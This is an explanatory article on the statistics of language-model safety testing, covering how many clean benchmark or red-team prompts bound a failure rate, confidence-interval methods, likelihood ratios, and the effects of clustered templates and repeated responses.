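# What finite benchmark and red-team prompt sets can certify about language model behaviour on unseen inputs

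## What a prompt set samples and what it might be asked to prove

A large language model takes a text prompt and returns a text response. Developers, regulators and outside testers examine these models by sending them a list of prompts and counting how many responses are toxic, biased or dangerous, or reveal private data. They then use the count as evidence about how the model will respond to prompts they did not send. According to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. Whether results from the tested prompts generalise to the untested ones is mostly a statistical question, and much of the relevant statistics is decades old. But those older methods require a population and a random sample from it, and many prompt sets have neither.

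### Prompts, responses and graders

Models process text as tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up or the response reaches a length limit. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the product of these steps:

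$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \Pr(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

Any single response is one draw from a very large set of possible ones. Nazeri and colleagues sampled repeatedly from one model with one prompt at two settings of the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of AI institutes, some variation between runs remains even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how providers batch requests.

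The set of possible prompts is finite but far too large to test in full. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts its size near $10^{10000}$ for a model that can take in 2,000 tokens at once. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are $10^5$ choices at each of 2,000 positions, which makes $(10^5)^{2000} = 10^{10000}$ sequences. Testing ten billion prompts a day for a century would cover fewer than $10^{15}$ of them. Most of the sequences are gibberish, but a tester cannot simply exclude those, because some incoherent strings work as jailbreaks, texts that get a model past its safety training.

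A grader decides which responses count as failures. It may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Graders make mistakes, but even one that made none would affect the result, because a different standard would count different responses. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate always depends on the prompting procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling settings as well as the model, so changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

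A benchmark is a set of prompts with a scoring rule that testers reuse to compare models. A red-team prompt set consists of prompts that people or programs write to make a model fail. Both are usually curated, meaning that someone chose or wrote the prompts for their content rather than drawing them at random from a defined population. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89% use fixed, predefined data. In 79%, the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. Some benchmark developers call that share a probability, but the paper recommends "observed frequency".

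### Two sources of chance

When a user gets a bad response, chance has entered twice: in which prompt arrived, and in which response the software happened to sample for it. Let $D$ be a distribution over prompts, a rule that gives each possible prompt its probability of arriving. Let $g(x,y)$ equal 1 if the grader counts response $y$ to prompt $x$ as a failure, and 0 otherwise. Jones and colleagues use the term elicitation probability for the chance that one fixed prompt produces the failure when the software samples a single response:

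$$p(x) = \sum_y \Pr(y \mid x)\, g(x,y)$$

The failure rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities over the prompts, and so a double average, over responses and then over prompts:

$$F = \sum_x D(x)\, p(x)$$

The failure rate $F$ is defined only for a specified prompt distribution $D$. If $D$ is the deployment distribution, the prompts the model receives in use, then $F$ is the failure rate users experience. A test estimates $F$ only for the test distribution, from which its prompts were drawn.

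Two hypothetical models show why the averages should be kept separate. Model A always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Both have a failure rate of 1%, and a test that takes one response per prompt cannot distinguish them. But someone who submits the same prompt 100 times to model B has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%, of getting at least one failure, whereas resubmitting a prompt to model A never changes whether it fails. Real models partly resemble model B. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, including prompts that the model refuses on most attempts.

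Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with the law of total variance. For a single pass-or-fail response it becomes

$$F(1-F) = \operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)] + \operatorname{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]$$

where the first term on the right comes from differences between prompts and the second from the sampling of responses. The total is 0.0099 for both invented models. For A all of it sits in the first term, for B all of it in the second. Sampling more responses per prompt averages the second term away. It does nothing to the first, which a tester can only bring down with more prompts.

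*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. That average doesn't show how differently the results varied within each set. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent when a question was repeated, but their performance differed less from one question to another.

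It also matters whether a published count describes prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but 4 in 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive responses, and nobody outside the company can work out the rate per response because the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

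### Three claims about one chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot and counts an answer as a failure if it recommends more than the maximum dose on the label. A tester draws 300 prompts at random from last month's log, samples one response to each, and has a pharmacist grade the responses.

The weakest claim the tester might make is that the chatbot can fail. If the chatbot recommends an overdose in response to prompt 212, that proves the claim, regardless of the other 299 answers. The tester doesn't need to define a population or draw prompts from it at random, so a prompt that a red-teamer invented would work equally well.

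A more useful claim is that the chatbot fails on at most 1% of the prompts in the log. Suppose all 300 answers pass. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would happen with probability $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, and at higher rates it would be rarer still. So either the rate is below 1% or the tester got a result that had at most about a 5% chance of occurring. This is decent evidence, but only for last month's log, this pharmacist's grading and these sampling settings. A certificate is such a bound stated together with the distribution, grader and settings for which it holds. One failure among the 300 would not refute the claim, because a chatbot with a rate well under 1% will sometimes produce one, but the tester would need a larger sample to show that the rate is that low.

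The final, universal claim is that the chatbot never recommends an overdose, whatever the prompt. The 300 good answers are very weak evidence for this. A chatbot that fails on one prompt in 10,000 passes this test 97% of the time, yet at a million prompts a month it gives about a hundred dangerous answers. A single bad answer would prove that the chatbot can fail and so refute the universal claim, but no run of good answers, however long, can prove that it never fails.

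Programmers have long known this asymmetry. Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none, because there are far too many possible inputs for sampling to demonstrate correctness. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* rightly adds that if a function has finitely many inputs, a programmer can prove it correct by trying them all. That doesn't help with a language model, which has $10^{10000}$ possible inputs. Even one good response to each would not be enough, because the next sample for the same prompt might be bad.

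### What "95% confident" means

An upper confidence bound is a number calculated from test results by a fixed rule. For a 95% bound, the rule gives a number above the true failure rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. For 300 results with no failures, the bound is just under 1%.

The 95% refers to how often limits calculated this way would be right over very many studies. It is not the probability that this chatbot's failure rate is below 1%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list that reading among the common misinterpretations, since the true value either lies within the reported limits or it does not. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, trace the error to a confusion between what is known before seeing the data and what is known after.

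The two readings can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a regulator runs the 300-prompt test on 1,000 chatbots, of which 990 have a failure rate of 1.2% and ten never fail. About 26 of the 990 will pass every prompt by luck, as will all ten that never fail. The recipe has worked as promised, because it gave too low a bound for only 26 chatbots in 1,000, well within the permitted 5%. Yet of the 36 chatbots given a bound of 1%, nearly three quarters fail more often than that. Bayesian methods can calculate how likely it is that a chatbot with a perfect score is one of the ten, but the regulator would first have to know or assume how many of the 1,000 never fail.

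Few people interpret confidence intervals correctly. In a survey of 562 Dutch students and researchers, only about 2% rejected all six false statements about a 95% interval, according to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026). Experience made no meaningful difference. Critics have faulted the questionnaire's method, but surveys elsewhere with the same questions also found high error rates.

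Greenland and colleagues note that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, a condition that matters even more for prompt sets. For the pharmacy, the main assumption is that the prompts are a random sample from the log.

### Where the population comes from

Suppose that, instead of using the log, three pharmacists write 300 tricky dosing questions, and the chatbot answers all of them safely. The tester can put 300 into the same formula and get the same 1%, but it is no longer 1% of any defined set of questions. The pharmacists' questions didn't come from a log, or from a procedure that might just as well have produced another 300. The pharmacists could have written different ones, but nobody can say with what probability.

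Statisticians who put error bars on benchmarks handle this problem by assuming, as Miller (2024) does in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. The assumption is useful for comparing models because it lets us estimate how much scores would vary with different questions. In an example of Wang's, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Another 100 questions from the same imagined population would typically shift such a score by about five, so a gap of two is too small to show which model is better. A safety bound depends on the assumption much more, because "at most 1%" is a claim entirely about prompts outside the test. Calling them "prompts similar to these" doesn't specify which prompts they are or how often each occurs.

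The tester has three sound options. The first is to draw prompts from records of real use, as in the pharmacy's first test. The second is to write a specification, an explicit random procedure that generates prompts and so defines a distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues do this by placing a string of randomly chosen tokens in front of a fixed set of prompts. The third is to drop the unseen prompts and treat the curated set as the entire population. Only the responses are then sampled at random, and repeated responses to the pharmacists' 300 questions support a sound statement about those 300 questions. That may be enough if those are the questions the pharmacy worries about. NIST calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy", and warns that two models can differ significantly on the first and not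 on the second.

None of these options alone gives a failure rate for deployment. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester adds an assumption that links the two.

### Five questions, in order

NAAIMES tells evaluators to begin with the purpose of the test, then to define what they are measuring, and only afterwards to choose the test items and the scoring. In practice it is easy to begin in the middle, with a benchmark that somebody already has, and to look for a claim that fits. For conclusions about unseen prompts, the order should be this:

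1. What is the claim? "It can overdose a customer" calls for a search, "it does so on at most 1% of prompts" calls for a random sample, and "it never does" calls for something other than testing.
2. Which prompts is the claim about, and how often does each occur? Last month's log is an answer. "Typical customer questions" is not yet one.
3. How do the test prompts come out of that population, and how many responses does the tester sample for each, at what settings?
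4. Who or what grades the responses, and by what rule? The tester has to fix this before seeing any of them, since a rule that shifts during grading changes the event under count.
5. Which calculation matches the answers so far? A formula for independent random draws suits the pharmacy's sample from the log. Applied to the pharmacists' own 300 questions, it produces the same figure with no population for the figure to describe.

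## How many clean results bound a failure rate

The bound of just under 1% for the pharmacy's 300 clean answers comes from one short equation. Suppose a chatbot has failure rate $p$, and a tester draws $n$ prompts independently from the test distribution and samples one response to each. Each response passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

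$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They limited it to series of more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. For 10 patients, they give 30% and 26%. Most prompt sets are large enough that the difference doesn't matter. A clean run on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, gives a bound of 0.57%, and a clean run on 2,100 prompts gives 0.14%.

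These numbers are upper bounds, but they are easily misread as estimates. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, regulators want companies to use $3/n$ when they assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. The guide warns that this can make a reaction look more common than it is. A tester who reports 520 clean answers as "a failure rate of 0.57%" makes the same mistake, since the true rate could be lower, even zero.

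### Allowing for some failures

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, extends the same reasoning to a test with $k$ failures. Its upper bound is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance of occurring:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With $k=0$, only the first term remains, which is $(1-p)^n$ again. Other values of $k$ have no such simple solution, but the bound is a percentile of the beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which any statistics package can compute. One failure in 520 prompts raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. Five failures raise it to 2.0%, about twice the observed frequency.

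For the 4 prompts in 328 from the Claude 2 model card, the observed frequency is 1.2% and the one-sided upper bound is 2.8%. Kaur reports 0.33% to 3.09% for the same data, because a two-sided interval splits the permitted 5% error between its two ends. The two-sided upper bound is also higher for clean results, at 0.71% for 0 in 520. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version to bound the elicitation probability of a single prompt, so their $n$ is the number of responses.

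A tester who wants to show that a failure rate is below 1% needs 299 prompts if none fails, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. The tester has to choose the number of prompts in advance or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data. Starting with 299 prompts and extending to 473 if one fails gives a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

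### Two formulas that go wrong near zero

Many evaluation reports use a normal approximation instead. It takes the observed frequency $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$$

The formula estimates uncertainty from the observed failure rate, so if there are no failures, $\hat p = 0$, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula is also unreliable in less extreme cases. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

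Coverage is much worse when failures are rare. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that with a true rate of 0.1% and about 600 trials, the 95% interval contains the true rate only 45.2% of the time. Almost all of the shortfall comes from clean results. A system with that rate has no failures in 600 trials 55% of the time, and the formula then gives an interval containing only zero.

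Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and consider Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary. Their advice is reasonable for error bars on a benchmark score, but a certificate needs at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. Clopper-Pearson guarantees this by construction, while the Wilson interval achieves it only approximately.

Hoeffding's inequality errs in the opposite direction. It applies to the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1, and it gives the upper bound

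$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For 0 failures in 520 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 5.4% on the failure rate, more than nine times the exact bound. For 0 in 2,100, it gives 2.7%, nearly nineteen times the exact bound. To lower the Hoeffding bound to 1% with no failures, a tester would need 14,979 prompts instead of 299. The bound is loose because it has to hold even for scores that vary as much as possible, which for pass-or-fail results means a failure rate of one half, and results with a rate near zero vary far less. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which discusses how to test language models, points out that Hoeffding's margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, whereas a bound suited to rare events is almost inversely proportional to the number itself.

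*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification scheme for AI regulation based on Hoeffding's inequality. It concedes that such bounds are "notoriously conservative" and that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. For independent pass-or-fail results, Clopper-Pearson avoids most of this conservatism by giving a tighter bound from the same data at the same confidence level. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for bounding an average score, such as the mean of toxicity ratings from 0 to 1.

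### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

A bound identifies the failure rates that would make a clean result surprising, but not how far the result should move someone who already has a view of the model. Kaur approaches that question with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Under one, the model is risky and has failure rate $p_u$. Under the other it is acceptable and has a lower rate $p_s$, which Kaur mostly sets at half of $p_u$, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim a reduction of 50%. For a clean result the ratio is

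$$\Lambda_0 = \left[\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right]^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. The same number of clean answers changes the odds less when failures are rarer. For example, someone might think the two hypotheses equally likely before seeing 520 clean answers. If the failure rate is 1% for a risky model and 0.5% otherwise, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability that the model is risky falls from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

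Kaur uses the term false certification for a clean result from a model whose failure rate is the risky rate $p_u$. With $n$ prompts, the probability of this is $(1-p_u)^n$. Keeping it below 5% takes 299 prompts for a risky rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%, which is the rule of three solved for the number of prompts instead of the rate. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts.

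A more surprising result concerns the value of a single failure. One failure in $n$ prompts has the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{p_u}{p_s}\left[\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right]^{n-1}$$

Kaur measures evidence by the size of the ratio's logarithm, and on that scale one failure and a clean sheet carry equal weight when

$$p_u \approx \frac{\ln(p_u/p_s)}{2n(1-p_s/p_u)}$$

For 520 prompts and a halving of the rate, the failure and the clean sheet are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%. The failure is stronger evidence below that rate and weaker evidence above it. At 1%, the clean sheet provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the failure, which Kaur describes as the clean sheet outweighing the failure.

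At 1%, a run with no failures and a run with one failure both favour the acceptable model, so "outweighing" is misleading because it suggests that the two results point in opposite directions. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail 5.2 of the 520 prompts on average, and a model with a 0.5% rate would fail 2.6. One failure is fewer than either, so it favours the acceptable model by almost 7 to 1. Kaur notes that one failure counts against the model only below about 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate. A run with no failures therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only between 0.13% and 0.27%, which is a much narrower finding than the general statement.

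### What the choice of hypotheses does

These results depend heavily on comparing the risky model with one that fails half as often. Suppose the acceptable model fails once in a million prompts instead of once in 200, while the risky one still fails 1% of the time. A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts now favours the acceptable model by 186 to 1, up from 14 to 1. A single failure, which favoured the acceptable model before, now favours the risky one by 54 to 1, only because the tester changed the definition of "acceptable". If the acceptable rate is exactly zero, one failure rules out the acceptable model with certainty, but no number of clean results can do the same for the risky model.

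Sample sizes depend less on the choice of alternative hypothesis. When the risky rate is 1%, a tester needs 458 clean answers to shift the odds tenfold if the alternative is 0.5%, and 230 if it is near zero. Distinguishing 1% from 0.9% would take about 2,280. A near-zero alternative therefore at best halves the number needed for an alternative half the risky rate. Kaur's main conclusion still holds that at a rate of one in 10,000, a few thousand clean prompts are weak evidence whichever hypotheses are compared.

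How much evidence is enough depends on what is at stake. Kaur writes $L$ for the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and $O_0$ for the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Releasing is the better choice once the likelihood ratio is at or below

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio of risky to safe has to fall to 0.01. If the safe failure rate is half the risky one, that takes 915 clean prompts for a risky rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. For the 1% rate, the tester needs 478 clean prompts if the prior odds are 9 to 1 that the model is safe, and 1,351 if they are 9 to 1 that it is unsafe.

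The loss ratio of 100 does not fit well with the halved failure rate. A model that fails 0.5% of the time does half as much harm as one that fails 1% of the time, so it is hard to see why releasing the first would be fine and releasing the second a disaster. The ratio makes more sense when the acceptable model hardly ever fails.

The prior odds are also hard to choose, because there is no neutral default. If a tester treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, 520 clean answers give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when nothing is assumed to be known, gives 0.37%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should therefore use a prior that reflects what they know, and that using 95% bounds out of caution can lead to worse decisions. For example, if all rates are equally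 likely beforehand, a model with no failures in 520 prompts has an upper bound of 0.57%, and a model with five failures in 2,100 has one of 0.50%. Someone who picks the lower bound gets the model with five known failures, even though its expected failure rate under the same prior is about 50% higher than the other model's.

### Comparing two models takes more prompts

Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites for statistical power, in this case the probability of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. AdvBench had 22.6%. Reaching the conventional 80% would take 3,679 prompts for each model.

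Kaur's audit compared the eight suites only by number of prompts, because it applied the same failure rates, taken from published estimates, to all of them. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too readily, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither measures how often a model produces harmful text. Kaur acknowledges these limits and says that the mathematics is elementary. The audit supports a conclusion about any test with a few hundred prompts, but provides little information about these eight in particular.

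Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to bound a rate below 1%, but none has adequate power to detect the halving. With 520 prompts each, the two models would fail 5.2 and 2.6 times on average. The expected gap of 2.6 is slightly smaller than its standard deviation of 2.8, because chance affects both counts. Bounding one model's rate compares only one noisy count with a fixed limit. Kaur's figure assumes separate samples, and testers can do somewhat better by giving both models the same prompts if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

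But setting 299 against 3,679 exaggerates the difference, because the 299-prompt test limits the chance that a bad model passes but not the chance that a good one fails. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. To give that model an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 1,940 prompts and a rule that allows up to 12 failures. That is still far fewer than the 7,358 responses the comparison requires.

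### From a bound to failures in use

Multiplying an upper bound on the failure rate by the number of uses gives an upper bound on the expected number of failures. This assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the test prompts were drawn independently, which is not true of related prompts.

| Clean prompts | 95% upper bound | Expected failures in a million uses, at most | Expected failures in a billion uses, at most |
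|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 | 9.9 million |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | 1.4 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 30,000 |

To lower the upper bound to one expected failure, the tester needs three times as many clean prompts as there will be uses. Even then a failure is quite possible, because a system that fails on average once per million uses has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses. Showing that this chance is at most 5% takes about 58 million clean prompts. Methods that do more than count failures can reduce these numbers, but they require extra assumptions.

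Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take on average more than a million years to appear when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing ten thousand copies in parallel.

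They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For six experimental programs, they calculated that finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Separate teams make similar mistakes on the same hard inputs, and the only direct way to measure how often this happens is to test until versions fail together.

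If a chatbot's model fails on one prompt in a thousand and the filter behind it misses one bad answer in a thousand, the developer can multiply the two rates to get one failure in a million only if the filter misses no more than one in a thousand of the bad answers the model actually produces. To establish the combined rate without that assumption, the developer would have to run about three million prompts through both and see no failure.

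Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. An observer with no prior belief who sees a system run for some time without failure should give it an even chance of running as long again. By that reasoning, after 520 clean prompts, the chance that the next 520 will all be clean is one in two, and the chance that the next million will all be clean is about 1 in 1,900. Strong prior beliefs can raise these probabilities, but then nearly all of the confidence comes from those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to claim a median of a million hours to failure after a thousand hours of testing essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

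None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. Butler and Finelli found that a system which receives one input a month could be tested to their standard in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. Similarly, after three million clean prompts, the upper bound for a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a year is one expected failure in a century. In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who thought they had set a hard numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but that this left other sources of doubt, such as whether the program that judges the outputs is trustworthy. For a language model that program is the grader, and if it catches only half of the failures, the true upper bound is twice the calculated one, however many prompts the tester runs.

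## When test prompts are related, reused or already known to the model

The formula $(1-p)^n$ includes a factor of $1-p$ for each prompt, which is correct only if the result on one prompt does not help predict the result on another. Many prompt sets violate that condition. For example, a tester might write "How can I make ___ at home?" and fill the gap with 25 different substances. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others, so the other 24 add less evidence than 24 unrelated prompts would.

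### Templates and paraphrases

Statisticians call a group of related prompts a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same cluster. If each template has its own failure rate $q$, and the failure rate over all templates is $F$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{F(1-F)}$$

When $\rho$ is 0, results for prompts from the same template are no more alike than results for any other prompts. When $\rho$ is 1, prompts from the same template either all pass or all fail.

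Correlation between outcomes on prompts from the same template makes the observed failure frequency less precise. With $m$ prompts per template and correlation $\rho$, the variance of that frequency is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent prompts. Dividing the number of prompts by this factor, called the design effect, gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision.

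The effect can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compares standard errors that allow for clusters with ones that ignore them. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error is 3.05 times the other. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9.3, so DROP's 9,622 questions give only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio is 1.88, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28. Both ratios are for correct answers, and the correlation between harmful answers could be quite different.

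Suppose a tester writes 40 templates, makes 25 prompts from each, and sees no failures in the 1,000 responses. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 294, so the formula for clean results gives a bound of 1.0%. If each template amounts to a single draw, the sample size is 40 and the bound is 7.2%.

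Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the formula is only a rough method, because the design effect is a correction to a variance. The bound for a clean result depends on something else, the probability of seeing no failures at all. A beta-binomial model calculates this directly. It assumes that each template's failure rate comes from a beta distribution with mean $p$, and that prompts from the template then fail independently at that rate. The probability that all $m$ prompts from one template pass is

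$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{p}{1+j\rho/(1-\rho)}\right)$$

The first prompt from a template counts in full, and each later one counts for less. When $\rho$ is 0.1, the 25th counts about a quarter as much as the first. The bound comes from raising the product to the power of 40, because there are 40 templates, and setting the result equal to 0.05.

| $\rho$ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
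|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 294 | 1.0% | 0.61% |
| 0.3 | 122 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 77 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

So the rough method is too pessimistic for this clean result, by a factor of up to about two. The beta distribution is also an assumption, and other distributions of template failure rates with the same $\rho$ of 0.1 give bounds from 0.33% to 0.82%.

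A bigger difficulty is that a test with no failures provides no estimate of $\rho$. Every template has the same observed failure rate, zero, and even a standard error that allows for clusters is zero. The tester has to estimate $\rho$ from other data, such as results from models that did fail on the same templates. NIST fits a generalized linear mixed model to the results of 22 language models together to estimate how difficult each question is. The same approach could show how much templates differ, though a safer model's failures may cluster more than those of the models used for the estimate.

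If the tester cannot justify a value of $\rho$, they should report the 7.2% bound, which holds for any correlation as long as the 40 templates are a random sample. A better design uses 200 templates with five prompts from each, which lowers the worst-case bound to 1.5% with the same number of clean responses.

### Several responses to one prompt

Responses to the same prompt also form a cluster. Suppose a tester samples ten responses to each of 300 prompts and all 3,000 pass. If every prompt has the same elicitation probability, the responses are independent and the bound is 0.1%. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the nine extra responses per prompt add no information and the bound is still 1%. The 1% bound is valid in both cases and every case between them, because a prompt can't be more likely to pass on all ten responses than on a single one.

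The 2023 Claude 2 model card shows how much an upper bound on the failure rate can depend on whether prompts or responses are counted. Each of 328 prompts received five responses, and 4 prompts were flagged, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses (0.24% to 1.2%) were harmful. Kaur notes that, according to the card, about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, as would be expected if responses to the same prompt are correlated. Treating the result as 4 failures in 1,640 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.56%, a fifth of the 2.8% that the per-prompt count supports.

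A count of flagged prompts also depends on how many responses the testers sample per prompt. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 10% has a 41% chance of producing at least one failure in five responses and a 65% chance in ten. Two developers who both report "4 of 328 prompts" may have models with very different failure rates if one sampled more responses per prompt.

Whether to spend a budget on prompts or on responses depends on where the variation is. With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the variance of the observed failure frequency is

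$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ and $V_{\text{within}}$ are the two terms of Wang's decomposition, for differences between prompts and for the sampling of responses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through a case where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so $V_{\text{within}}$ is twice $V_{\text{between}}$. Going from one response to two cuts the variance by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

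For a fixed total number of responses, new prompts never give a higher variance than repeats. In the same example, 100 prompts with ten responses each give four times the variance of 1,000 prompts with one response each. Repeats make sense when a new prompt costs much more than another response. If writing and checking a prompt costs $c$ times as much as sampling and grading a response, the best number of responses per prompt is $\sqrt{c\,V_{\text{within}}/V_{\text{between}}}$, which is ten in this example if $c$ is 50. Repeats are also the right choice if the tester only wants to know about a fixed set of prompts. NIST points out that the usual standard error is too large for that purpose, because it includes uncertainty about which questions the benchmark might have contained.

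*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation between repeated responses, unless zero is the setting of interest. Doing so would be especially misleading in a safety test, because a model that fails on a prompt once in ten attempts at the normal temperature may never fail on it at zero.

### Many categories

Safety reports usually break results down by type of harm. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts independently, 50 in each of 20 categories, and the model passes all of them. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate in each category is then 5.8%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the 20 is too low can be as high as 64%.

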